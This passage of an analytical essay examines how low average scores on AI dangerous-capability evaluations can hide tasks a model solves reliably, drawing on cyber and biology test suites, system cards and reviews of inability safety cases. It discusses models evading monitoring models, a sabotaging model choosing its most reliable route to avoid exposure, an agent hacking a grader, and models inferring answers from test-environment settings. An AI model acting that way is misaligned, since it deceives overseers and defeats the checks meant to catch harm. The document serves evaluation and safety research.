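Low scores matter most to arguments that AI systems cannot do something, but most of these studies report averages that are not low. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) reports low scores but no repeated attempts. The XLANG Lab and its collaborators gave agents 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim by combining receipts in an email account, charges on a bank's website and a form on an old company portal. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. With a limit of 500 steps, success rates ranged from 2.8% for Qwen 3.7-Plus to 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

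The paper's analysis of how agents behave uses one run per model, so it can't show how many successes would repeat. If the averages are accurate, Qwen 3.7-Plus could reliably solve anywhere from 0 to 3 tasks, and GPT-5.5, which averages 13.0%, anywhere from 0 to 15.

Breaking the results down by task length doesn't show whether a system solves some tasks reliably. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes, so the tasks are clearly not equally hard. But if a system averages 13% and its rate in every length band is between zero and 24%, differences between the bands can account for at most about 13% of the variance in its results. The rest could arise because the system always solves some tasks and never solves others of similar length, or it could be luck.

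Partial credit can't replace repeated attempts either, because an agent that overlooks the same late email every time can earn most of the points on a task and still have p = 0. GPT-5.5 earned about half the available points. That may reflect many near misses, but it doesn't show that the model would complete those tasks on another try.

Three of the results already described involve repeated attempts and low or fairly low averages, but they differ in the share of tasks solved reliably. GPT-4o averaged 6.6% on the hardest GAIA questions and solved none of them reliably. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 8.3% on mathematics problems and reached a success rate of 80% on only 1.1% of them. Nguyen's agent, which had a higher average, succeeded on every attempt at nearly 8% of its tasks.

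If all tasks were equally hard, almost no task would have a perfect record in any of the three cases, so the differences between tasks are real. But only the last distribution looks bimodal. The first two look skewed, with most tasks' success rates near zero and few or none near one.

These three results are a weak basis for predicting what a dangerous-capability suite with a 4% average contains. None comes from such a suite, and none involves a leading model of 2026. Applying the correlation that Zhou and colleagues found on coding problems would also be a mistake, because the beta-binomial model's prediction for a low mean depends heavily on that correlation.

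### When a low average is what it seems

Some suites with low averages contain no easy tasks. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied existing results from Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 competition mathematics problems. Each model had made 10,000 attempts at each problem, enough to measure success rates far below 1%.

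When the researchers fitted a curve to the success rates, they had to add a parameter for the highest rate, because in most of their data sets it was about 0.01 or 0.1 rather than 1. (These data sets include a second one, on attempts to bypass models' safety training.) If the best task has a success rate of 0.1, the repeat success rate can't exceed 0.1, and every success is lucky. An evaluator would then be right to conclude from a low average that the model solves nothing reliably.

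The problems were still far from equally hard. The original purpose of the research was to explain how pass@k grows with the number of attempts. Across the suite, it follows a power law:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b).

For the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, a is 4.1 and b is 0.37. The fitted curve implies that the model solves about 1.6% of problems with one attempt, 47% with 100 attempts and 87% with 10,000. If every problem had the same 1.6% chance of being solved on each attempt, the model would solve 81% of them with 100 attempts.

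The power law is puzzling because no individual problem follows it. If a problem has p = 0.01, each attempt has a 99% chance of failing, so every 69 attempts halve the chance that the problem is still unsolved. For the suite as a whole, once most problems are solved, each halving of the unsolved share takes about 6.5 times as many attempts as the model has made so far.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of problems with very low success rates. If p is a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt, then after k attempts the model has almost certainly solved every problem with p well above 1/k. The problems still unsolved are mostly those with p around 1/k or lower, which is about 0.01 or lower after 100 attempts and about 0.001 or lower after 1,000. The unsolved share therefore depends on how many such problems the suite contains.

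The share of problems left unsolved would follow a power law in the number of attempts if each tenfold increase in attempts left the same fraction of the remaining problems unsolved. This happens when the density of success probabilities p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1). The share of problems with p below a small threshold is then proportional to the threshold raised to the power b. With b = 0.37, lowering the threshold by a factor of ten reduces that share by a factor of only 2.3, so many problems remain at progressively higher levels of difficulty.

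By the theorem, a density of this form near zero produces a power law in −log(pass@k) for large k, and the converse holds under mild technical conditions.

In a real suite, the power law can hold only over a limited range of k. A finite set of tasks has a lowest non-zero success rate, and once k is well above the inverse of that rate, the remaining failures on solvable tasks shrink exponentially as k grows. If some tasks have p = 0, pass@k levels off below 100%. In pattern B, pass@k is flat from the start, so no power law appears.

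Success rates like Pythia's are also hard to recognise in an evaluation with few attempts. When p = 0.01, a model fails all four of its attempts at a problem 96% of the time. A chart of four-attempt results would show almost all such problems as never solved, a few as mixed and practically none as always solved. Some of the 68 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never repaired could have similarly low success rates, and an attacker or a user with thousands of tries might eventually succeed on them. In a short evaluation, the clearest way to tell pattern B from a suite like Pythia's is therefore to check whether any tasks succeed every time.

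Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why so many data sets show a power law: test designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and researchers are more likely to report striking patterns. Both could also affect how often published results show success rates clustered near zero and one. The Pythia results show that a low average sometimes reflects uniformly poor performance, but not how common this is among today's agents, which are far more capable and face very different tasks.

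A power law by itself also does not rule out reliable success, because it depends only on the tasks with success rates near zero. If the original set of 128 problems gained one that the 12-billion-parameter model always solves, the model's single-attempt average would rise from about 1.6% to 2.4%. The exponent b would stay the same and the unsolved share at large k would change by less than 1%, so a reader could not detect the new problem from the later part of the curve alone.

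## What a reliably solved task does to an inability argument

Written out, the inability argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any system able to cause the harm would pass the proxy tasks.
2. This system did not pass them, even though the evaluators drew out the best performance they could.
3. So this system is not able to cause the harm.

The conclusion follows if "pass" means the same thing in both premises. With a single task there is little room for confusion. With a suite of 50, "pass" can mean averaging above a threshold, solving at least one task or solving all of them. In the running example, where the system averages 4% and the threshold is the apprentices' 15%, the verdict depends on the meaning:

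| Meaning of "pass" | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average above 15% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| At least one task reliably solved | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Every task reliably solved | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Making the test easier to pass makes premise 1 easier to believe but premise 2 harder to establish. If passing means solving at least one of 50 hacking challenges, a system that could break into a power grid would almost certainly pass, but a developer can claim inability only for a system that solves none. If passing means solving every task, one failure is enough for premise 2, but premise 1 looks doubtful because a capable attacker may lack some skill that the suite tests and the attack doesn't require.

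If passing means a high average, premise 1 means that every dangerous system is good at a fairly wide range of tasks. Systems with patterns B and C are possible exceptions. People can easily miss this if they change what "passing" means partway through the argument, defending premise 1 by saying that a dangerous system would surely solve something, and premise 2 by saying that the average was low. Both statements can be true of a system with pattern B, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

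Developers can use measures other than the average. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) sets out an inability case, first published by Google DeepMind in 2025, that counts the challenges a model passes instead of averaging its success rates.

"Solve" is ambiguous too. The system in pattern A solves nothing reliably, yet in ten attempts per task it solves about 17 tasks at least once. Whether that is good enough for an attacker depends on what a failure costs. Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a chance d that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out. An attacker who keeps trying then gets in with probability

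p / (p + (1 − p)d).

Suppose an attacker keeps trying until they get in or are caught, with probability p of success on each attempt and probability d of being caught after each failure. With d = 0.5, the attacker's chance of getting in is 8% for p = 0.04 and 95% for p = 0.9. With d = 0, every attacker with a non-zero p gets in eventually. Reliability is therefore most valuable where failures are easy to notice. Where failures have no consequences, an evaluator should also worry about pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

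### The threshold in the cyber template

The template by Goemans and colleagues shows how many premises are needed to get from a suite score to a claim of safety. It first divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For novel attacks, which nobody can list in advance, it relies on monitoring after release. For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the AI system helps a "Technical Non-Expert" find and exploit security holes in critical national infrastructure at the level of a "Cybersecurity Apprentice", the next tier up.

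The developer then picks two suites of hacking challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them, and sets a threshold for each. To conclude from a score below the threshold that the system poses no concern under this risk model, the developer also has to argue that the tasks are good proxies, the threshold is adequate and the evaluation drew out the system's full ability.

Goemans and colleagues call a threshold adequate if the performance levels it separates correspond to how useful the system would be to real attackers. They would set it by having people of each tier attempt the suite with only internet search, or by asking experts to estimate the results. They concede that volunteers may not have a real attacker's motivation or constraints.

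A reliably solved task casts doubt on this premise. Comparing averages assumes that the system solves the same tasks as an apprentice, only less often. But the two tasks that the system solves in pattern B may be ones that no apprentice can solve. A non-expert whose target has the two weaknesses those tasks involve would then be better off with the system than with an apprentice's skills.

The comparison also leaves out what the non-expert contributes. Suppose the non-expert can solve five of the 50 tasks alone and the system always solves two others. Together they solve seven, or 14%, one percentage point short of the apprentices. If the system always solved three others instead of two, its own average would be only 6%, but the pair would reach 16% and cross the threshold.

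Pattern A isn't harmless by this standard either. With one attempt at each of the 45 tasks that the non-expert can't solve, the system adds 1.8 solved tasks on average, about the same as in pattern B. With ten attempts at each, it adds 15, which brings the total to about 40% of the suite. The non-expert can recognise the successes without any skill because a captured flag is unmistakable. An adequate threshold therefore has to specify a number of attempts.

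The template allows for experiments in which people work with the system, which would measure the combined effect directly. Goemans and colleagues describe these experiments as expensive and methodologically difficult, so often the only available result is the system's score when working alone.

They also list reasons to doubt their own premises. One is that abilities interact, so adding up scores within or between suites may not represent everything the system could do in reality. Another is that evaluators may have commercial incentives to choose tasks the system does badly on. A human baseline protects against the crudest way of doing this. If an evaluator adds 50 tasks that neither the system nor the apprentices can solve, the averages fall to 2% and 7.5% and the comparison barely changes. But adding 50 tasks that apprentices solve half the time and the system never solves would raise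 the apprentices' average to 32.5% and lower the system's to 2%, making the system look much further from danger even though it hasn't lost any ability.

Noise in the human baselines further weakens the comparison. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists this noise and the comparison's reversal on two of the five tasks as one of several open doubts about a safety case that adopts part of Google DeepMind's argument. A single average over the five tasks would hide the reversals.

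### Weakest stage, strongest route

The right way to summarise a suite depends on how its tasks relate to the harm. If five tasks represent five stages of an attack, all of them necessary, a system with success rates of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 averages 80% but never completes the attack. If the tasks instead represent five separate ways into a network, any one of which is enough, a system with rates of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 averages only 20% but gets in every time.

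| Success rates on the five tasks | Average | Chance of causing the harm if all five are necessary | Chance if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.8 on each | 80% | 33% | almost 100% |
| 0.2 on each | 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 20% | 0% | 100% |

(The middle rows assume that the outcomes are independent and that the system makes one attempt at each task.)

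If every stage is necessary, the chance of completing the chain can't exceed the success rate on the weakest stage. A low average is then strong evidence of inability. If the n stages are independent and their success rates average m, the chance of completing the chain is at most m^n, so a system that averages 20% over five stages completes the chain at most 0.03% of the time.

If any one route is enough, the chance of harm is at least the success rate on the best route. The average guarantees only that this chance is no more than n × m, the number of routes times their average success rate. With five routes averaging 20%, that bound is already 100%, which rules nothing out. With 50 tasks averaging 4%, it is 200%, which is why the running example could include two reliably solved tasks.

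A low average is also weak evidence that a system has no usable route. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* applies confirmation theory, which measures evidence by how much more likely a result would be if a claim were true than if it were false. A system with one route that always works in a suite of 50, and no other ability, averages 2%. A system with no route averages zero. Both score below 15%, so knowing only that a system scored below 15% doesn't help distinguish between them. The review found weighing evidence this way a valuable exercise, though its outputs were not directly useful.

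#### Is the stage really necessary?

Some developers deliberately base their arguments on a stage where the model is weak. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct inability arguments, which rest on tests of the dangerous action itself, from indirect ones, which rest on evidence that the system lacks a skill the action requires. For manipulation, these skills include strategic planning and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe and want). Indirect tests are attractive here because a realistic direct test needs human participants for the model to manipulate.

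Google DeepMind's inability argument is that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and situational awareness (an understanding of itself and its circumstances). Showing that a model lacks either one would then be enough to show that it could not cause such harm. Phuong and colleagues ran five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and found no concerning level of either in the models they tested.

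A model's inability to complete one stage does not prevent harm if the model can get around that stage. *Lessons from External Review* disputes that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a single change that nobody was trying to hide passed the ordinary controls and caused the damage.

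The examples are good evidence that one privileged change can be catastrophic. They are weaker evidence about sabotage, since a colleague checking for honest mistakes might react differently to a change that looked deliberate. Knight Capital's loss was also below the $1 billion that the review uses as its financial threshold for severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike case alone shows that stealth isn't obviously a stage in every chain, and a low stealth score rules out only the chains that include it.

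#### A person can supply the missing stage

In misuse cases, the attacker is a person with a tool, so the weakest stage has to be weak for both. Consider a person who can carry out four stages of an attack but not the fifth, and a system that can carry out only the fifth:

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| System alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
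| Better of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an attack has five necessary stages. An AI system always completes one of them and never the others, while a group of attackers can reliably complete every stage except that one. With the system's help, the attackers can complete the attack every time. Yet the system averages only 20% across the five stages, and it would average 4% if the test suite also included 20 irrelevant tasks it couldn't solve. A reliably solved task can therefore undermine an inability argument even when every stage is necessary, if it is the stage that attackers lack.

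Retries also raise the chance of passing weak stages, unless the success rate at a stage is zero. A system with a 0.2 chance of success at each of five stages completes the chain 0.03% of the time in one pass. If the attacker can recognise success at each stage and gets ten tries at each, the system completes the chain 57% of the time.

Causing real harm usually takes several stages, each of which can be done in more than one way. An intruder must both find a security hole and exploit it, but almost any hole will do. Suppose a system averages 4% on a suite for finding holes and 4% on a suite for exploiting them, because it handles two kinds of hole perfectly in each suite. If it can exploit the same two kinds it can find, it can carry out a complete attack on any target that has one of them. If the kinds don't overlap, it can't complete any attack. For example, it might find flaws in login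 forms but be able to exploit only memory errors. The averages are the same in both cases, so to distinguish them an evaluator needs the results for each task and a record of which tasks belong to the same attack.

### Users repeat what works

A suite mean weights every task equally. Users have no reason to, because they can stop using a system for the tasks it fails and keep using it for the ones it completes.

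Suppose many users each try all 50 tasks once, then in each later round repeat only the tasks that worked in the previous one. Their success rate in the second round is the repeat success rate, which is 4% in pattern A, 100% in pattern B and 55% in pattern C. In pattern C, the users' success rate rises to 92% in the third round and 99% in the fourth, while in pattern A it stays at 4% in every round.

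This calculation assumes that nothing changes between rounds. In practice, software companies fix the holes that attackers exploit, and AI providers can block requests that resemble known abuse, so the system's success rate on a popular attack would fall. The selection also takes less time if users share their methods, because a newcomer can start with the task that already works.

A suite also doesn't necessarily reflect how common each task is outside it. Suppose an evaluator includes one challenge for each of 50 kinds of security hole, where one kind appears on a large share of the world's servers and another appears only on servers that no one still uses. A system that always solves the challenge for the common kind and no others would average 2%, the same as a system that always solves only the challenge for the obsolete kind.

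### When the average is the right measure

Claims about breadth or typical performance require an average. An employer deciding whether a system could replace a security apprentice wants to know how much of an apprentice's work it can do, which can't be judged from two tasks it solves reliably. A threat model also requires an average if the harm comes from general competence, such as an AI system running a long operation that keeps producing unfamiliar problems.

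The average is also right when the attacker can't choose the task. If someone wants to break into one particular facility and its weaknesses are effectively a random draw from the suite, the chance of success on one attempt is 4% in all three patterns. An attacker who tries 100 randomly chosen facilities once each also has the same prospects in every pattern, with four successes on average. The prospects differ between patterns when the attacker can try the same facility again or search for facilities with a known weakness. Attackers who want money from anyone can usually search, but someone with a grudge against one hospital may not be able to.

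Letting any single task decide the verdict is also a practical problem, because tasks can be faulty. Suppose each task in a suite has a 1% chance of containing a fault that lets a system pass without the relevant ability. A suite of 50 tasks would contain at least one such fault about 40% of the time, and a suite of 500 more than 99% of the time. If one solved task were enough to defeat a claim of inability, adding tasks would make a wrong verdict more likely, and almost no system could be judged incapable. Faults affect an average much less, since one misgraded task among 50 moves it by at most two percentage points.

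So it makes more sense to investigate a reliably solved task than to treat it as conclusive. Evaluators can keep the average as the main measure of general ability and separately explain any task that the system solves nearly every time.

### Innocent explanations and their tests

Many solved tasks can be explained without undermining the inability argument. The task may be trivial or a deliberately easy check that the tools work, the solution may have leaked into the training data, or the grader may have accepted a wrong answer. These explanations have different implications, so an evaluator can test for each one separately.

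Easy checks are the quickest explanation to confirm or rule out, because the suite's designers know which tasks they included as easy checks. The 50 hacking challenges in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* include two trivial ones. A system that solved those two every time and nothing else would average 4% and produce pattern B. That result would not be cause for alarm, but the evaluator can only conclude this if they can see which two tasks the system solved.

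For tasks without such a label, experts can judge whether the skill contributes to the harm, and a baseline can show whether the system adds anything. If technical non-experts with internet search solve the task in a few minutes, a system that also solves it gives them little they didn't have. However, AI can also increase the number of attacks, so a task that takes a person five minutes may still matter if a system can do it a million times. Goemans and colleagues leave this complication for further research.

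The main way to check for wrong grading is to read the transcripts, the full records of what a system did in each attempt. Goemans and colleagues recommend that independent reviewers do this, mainly to check whether the evaluators drew out the system's full ability. Reviewers can also check whether a success was real. Pattern B has only 20 successes in 500 attempts, so a reviewer could read the transcripts of all 20. Developers can give outside reviewers the access they need. For a pilot exercise that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

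If the transcripts show that the agent found the flag in a file that the evaluator had left accessible by mistake, the success is not evidence that the agent can find security holes, and the task needs repair. But if the agent got the flag by breaking into the grading software, the evaluator should hesitate to call the success false, because the agent did hack something, even though it didn't do the intended task.

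Leaks are harder to detect, because a model that remembers a solution may still give plausible reasoning. Around 34% of the tasks in HCAST, METR's suite of software tasks, have public solutions, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* infers that these 64 tasks are almost certainly in the training data of frontier models. Their presence there wouldn't show that a model solved any of them from memory, since it might have been able to solve them anyway.

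An evaluator can test whether the system remembered a solution or has the skill by writing new variants of the task. The variants require the same method but differ in details such as the program, the position of the hole and the flag. With five variants of each of the two solved tasks in pattern B and ten attempts at each variant, this takes 100 attempts, a fifth of the original evaluation. If the system solves the original task every time but fails all 50 attempts at the variants, its average success rate on the variants is below 6% with 95% confidence, and it probably remembered the solution. A moderate drop is harder to interpret because the variants may be more difficult than the original, which is a reason to have people attempt them too.

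The system may also solve two of the variants every time and never solve the other three. That would suggest that its skill is real but narrower than the evaluator had supposed, perhaps limited to one programming language.

Even a memorised solution can be dangerous. The answer to an invented puzzle is useless elsewhere, but if the challenge is built around a real vulnerability in widely used software, a system that has memorised the exploit can use it against any machine running that software without the fix. Failing the test on fresh variants would show that the system lacks the general skill, but not that it can't do harm.

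### What remains when none of them holds

If the reviewers have read the transcripts, the variants are new, experts consider the task relevant and non-experts can't do it, then the system has a real, reliable ability. A low average success rate doesn't change that, so the developer has to change the inability argument.

The most direct response is to narrow the claim from "the system cannot find security holes" to "the system cannot find security holes other than this kind", and to argue separately about what an attacker could do with that kind. The developer might show that exploiting it also requires a stage at which both the system and the relevant attackers fail. This is a legitimate repair, but it rests on evidence about that stage, not on the suite mean.

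The evaluator would also need to find out how far the ability extends, since one task may be the suite's only sample of a large field. They could test the system on 20 new tasks from that field. If it solves 18 of them, the suite's 4% average was low partly because the suite contained so few such tasks.

A solved task can also make the template's shortcut for choosing risk models unreliable. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test the easiest harmful scenarios, reasoning that a system that can't carry those out is unlikely to manage anything worse. This works if tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the system. If a system reliably solves a challenge that apprentices can't, but fails ones they find easy, that assumption doesn't hold, and the developer would have to test more demanding scenarios directly.

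If the claim can't be narrowed far enough, the remaining option is to stop relying on inability for that risk. Goemans and colleagues describe two alternatives: a control argument, that existing safeguards would prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument, that the system would behave well even though it could do otherwise. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* uses a control argument. It notes that many of the doubts it lists would defeat an inability argument on its own but matter less in a case that relies heavily on control, and it describes the case for removing the inability branch altogether as strong.

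### How much still rests on limited ability

Moving to other arguments is hard if the safeguards are weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about the risk of its models acting against human interests in high-stakes settings. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others concern the models' alignment and Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model is severely and pervasively misaligned without the company knowing, but says catastrophic harm from such a model is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

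METR researchers assessed that part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

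The review was relatively light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it isn't an independent measurement of what the models can do. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions. The review does show that, of the available arguments, knowledgeable outsiders relied mostly on inability. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already used limited ability as part of its reasoning about Claude Opus 4.

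A few reliably solved tasks would matter a lot for covert harm. A model trying to sabotage its developer's work could wait for a suitable opportunity, so its success rate on its best route would matter more than its average over all routes. A failed attempt might also expose it. By the formula above, if each failure carried an even chance of exposure, a model with a 4% success rate on every kind of sabotage would usually be exposed before it succeeded, while one with a 90% success rate on a single kind would nearly always succeed. The model would have to identify that kind, which is one reason evaluators test situational awareness as well as stealth.

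Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for another capability, automating AI research.

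## What published reports let a reader see

Outside readers can identify a reliably solved task only if the published figures reveal it. To check whether they do, a reader can try to construct two sets of per-task results that both match every published figure, one with a reliably solved task and one without. If both sets exist, the reader can't tell from the report whether the system solves any task reliably.

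The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety document Anthropic released with that model in June 2026, reports a test of whether the company's models can exploit flaws in Firefox 147, an old version of the browser. Starting from each of 50 categories of crash, a model gets five attempts to build an exploit that copies a secret, which ordinary JavaScript can't do. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in 22 of 250 attempts, or 8.8%. It could have succeeded on all five attempts in four categories and twice in another, or once in each of 22 categories. Either would give the same 8.8%, so a reader can't tell from the card whether Opus 4.8 reliably solves any category.

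Anthropic made five attempts at each category, so it could publish the counts without further testing. An evaluator who had tried each task only once would need to make more attempts first.

### Nine low results

The table below applies the test to nine low results from four documents published in 2026. Two are Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and for Claude Mythos 5.1, which followed in September. The other two are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI. Both compare Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

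The last column gives the largest number of reliably solved tasks consistent with the figures. This is the smaller of the Markov limit (the number of tasks times the mean, divided by 0.9) and the number of tasks solved at least once. The exception is CyScenarioBench, where combining the two figures gives a lower limit. All the limits ignore the small chance that a system failed a task it usually solves.

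| Source | Model and suite | Tasks | Attempts per task | Published figures | Most reliably solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Firefox exploits | 50 | 5 | Mean of 8.8% | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5, Firefox exploits | 50 | 5 | No full exploits | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1, OSS-Fuzz | About 830 | Not stated | Top score on 17 targets | 17 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1, DNA screening | 10 | Several | 1 solved, exactly once | 0 |
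| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Sandbox Bench | 22 | Not stated | 1 solved, with its category | 1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, DNA design | 550 | Not stated | Mean of 11.27% | 68 |
| Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol, CyScenarioBench | 10 | Not stated | Mean of 27%, 6 solved at least once | 2 |
| Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierCyber | 226 | Not stated | 34 solved, with rates by difficulty | 34 |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra, FrontierCyber's Elite tier | 7 | Not stated | None solved | 0 |

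All nine results are also consistent with a system that solves no task reliably, so a result hides reliably solved tasks whenever its value in the last column is above zero, as it is for six of the nine. This count doesn't estimate how common the problem is, because the nine are not a random sample of published results. None comes from a Google system card, and Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

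Google's 50 hacking challenges, described earlier, allow a similar check. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them, including one hard challenge, so it may reliably solve anywhere from none to 11 of the challenges, but at most one hard one. The UK AISI's short section in OpenAI's card covers whether a model can follow a constraint on what it writes in its reasoning. Sol did so on 48% of samples. It may always follow about half of the constraints, or it may follow each of them about half the time.

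The OSS-Fuzz result is the largest case of a low average in the table. The model gets an entry point into fully patched open-source software and must find and exploit a flaw without hints about where to look. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 took over the program's control flow, the highest grade, on 17 of roughly 830 targets, or 2%. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, did so in 13 trials and Claude Opus 5 in 4. Mythos 5.1 might defeat those 17 targets every time, or they might belong to a larger set that it defeats only occasionally.

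For CyScenarioBench, a suite of long, multi-stage attacks, Irregular gives the mean success rate and OpenAI's card adds the number of scenarios that Sol solved at least once. Together, these figures show that Sol could have had a success rate of 90% or more on at most two scenarios. The mean was 27% over ten scenarios, so the individual rates sum to 2.7. Three scenarios at 0.9 would account for that whole total, leaving nothing for the other three of the six scenarios that Sol solved at least once.

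Dividing the mean by the share of tasks solved at least once gives the average success rate on those tasks. A result of 90% or more would mean that at least one task had an observed success rate that high. Sol averaged 27% and solved 60% of tasks at least once, which gives 45%. Astra averaged 59% and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, which gives 66%, so it could have solved anywhere from zero to six scenarios reliably.

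Irregular sorts the FrontierCyber challenges, which involve attacks on real software and hardware, by predicted difficulty. Sol succeeded on 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Because the predicted tiers don't match what Sol finds hard, a reader can't use them to guess which challenges it solves reliably. Astra also did better on Hard challenges (39%) than on Medium ones (30%).

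### What the developers conclude from low scores

OpenAI treats Astra as having reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its framework, so its safety argument doesn't depend on low hacking scores. Low scores matter more in biology, where OpenAI concludes that Astra falls short of Critical.

One of the four tests behind that conclusion asks a model to predict how mutations change the behaviour of SHP2, a human protein. The score is the mean R² across three sets of laboratory measurements, where R² measures how well the predictions match the results. Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60. That mean could come from three scores of 0.40, or from one of 0.90 and two of 0.15. Biologists would need the three separate scores to judge whether accurate predictions on one set would matter.

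An older test in the same card required models to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to 11 particular proteins, with 50 tasks for each protein. A model won a task if its design beat that of Ledidi, a free design program. Astra's 11.27% corresponds to 62 wins in 550 tasks, which could be all 50 tasks for one protein and 12 of the rest. OpenAI's threshold for concern was a 90% win rate. A model that beat Ledidi every time on nine of the 11 proteins and never on the other two would average 82%, below the threshold. OpenAI is retiring the test because another computer model, rather than a laboratory, judges the designs, not because the average can hide such results.

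Anthropic applies an even stricter rule when it tests whether a model can get dangerous DNA orders past synthesis companies' screening. The result reaches even the "low concern" level only if the model meets all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens, so a model that did so every time for nine of the ten would miss it. Anthropic doesn't use a miss on this test to claim that Mythos 5.1 lacks the ability. It doubts that the grading reflects real-world success, plans to drop the test, and treats Mythos 5.1 as possibly able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

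Anthropic relies more directly on a low rate for its claim, discussed earlier, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In LinuxArena, one of the tests behind the claim, Mythos 5.1 got past a monitoring model in 22% of cases with reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. The passage that updates the claim gives these rates but not the number of tasks, so a reader can't calculate even the upper limit.

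### Zeros and high averages

An average of zero or 100% over several attempts per task leaves much less doubt about which tasks a model solves reliably. Claude Sonnet 5 produced no full Firefox exploits in 250 attempts. If it had a 0.9 chance of success in some category, the probability of failing all five attempts in that category would be 1 in 100,000. Occasional success is harder to rule out, because five failures in a category chosen in advance are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success probability of up to 0.45.

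A high average guarantees that a model succeeded on every attempt in some minimum number of categories. Mythos 5.1 failed only five of its 250 attempts on the Firefox suite. Those failures can affect at most five categories, so it must have a perfect record in at least 45 of the 50. Mythos 5 failed 29 times, which guarantees at least 21 perfect records. Claude Opus 5 failed 119 times, enough to put a failure in every category, so it could have anywhere from zero to 26 perfect records.

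Irregular's third suite has 22 short challenges in three areas. Astra averaged 100% in network attacks, 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% in evasion. It solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. Without a per-task table, a reader can work out that Astra solved every challenge in the first two areas on every attempt, and that the two challenges it never solved were both in evasion.

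A score of 100% doesn't always mean success on every attempt. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Under the scoring rule OpenAI uses, a model earns full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts ends with the model running its own code. Astra's 100% could therefore mean anywhere from one to five successes per flaw. Anthropic's measure has the same name, "Cap%", but is based on three randomly chosen attempts. Anthropic also reports a total of 222 full exploits in 410 runs, which is closer to what a reader needs.

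A model can score zero for reasons other than inability. In one test in OpenAI's card, a model had to pick the only one of five candidate proteins that binds to a target. Astra scored 0.0%, and so did a version trained not to refuse. If naming one candidate per task counted as an answer, picking at random would score about 20%, so the zero probably reflects how the models answered more than what they know. OpenAI is retiring this test too. It found that some earlier versions of the model had learned from the name of a setting in the test environment that there was only one correct answer.

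A published refusal count lets readers see some false zeros. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, or 90.00% with refusals counted as correct. These scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Astra's true ability lies somewhere between the two scores, as does the expert baseline of 80%.

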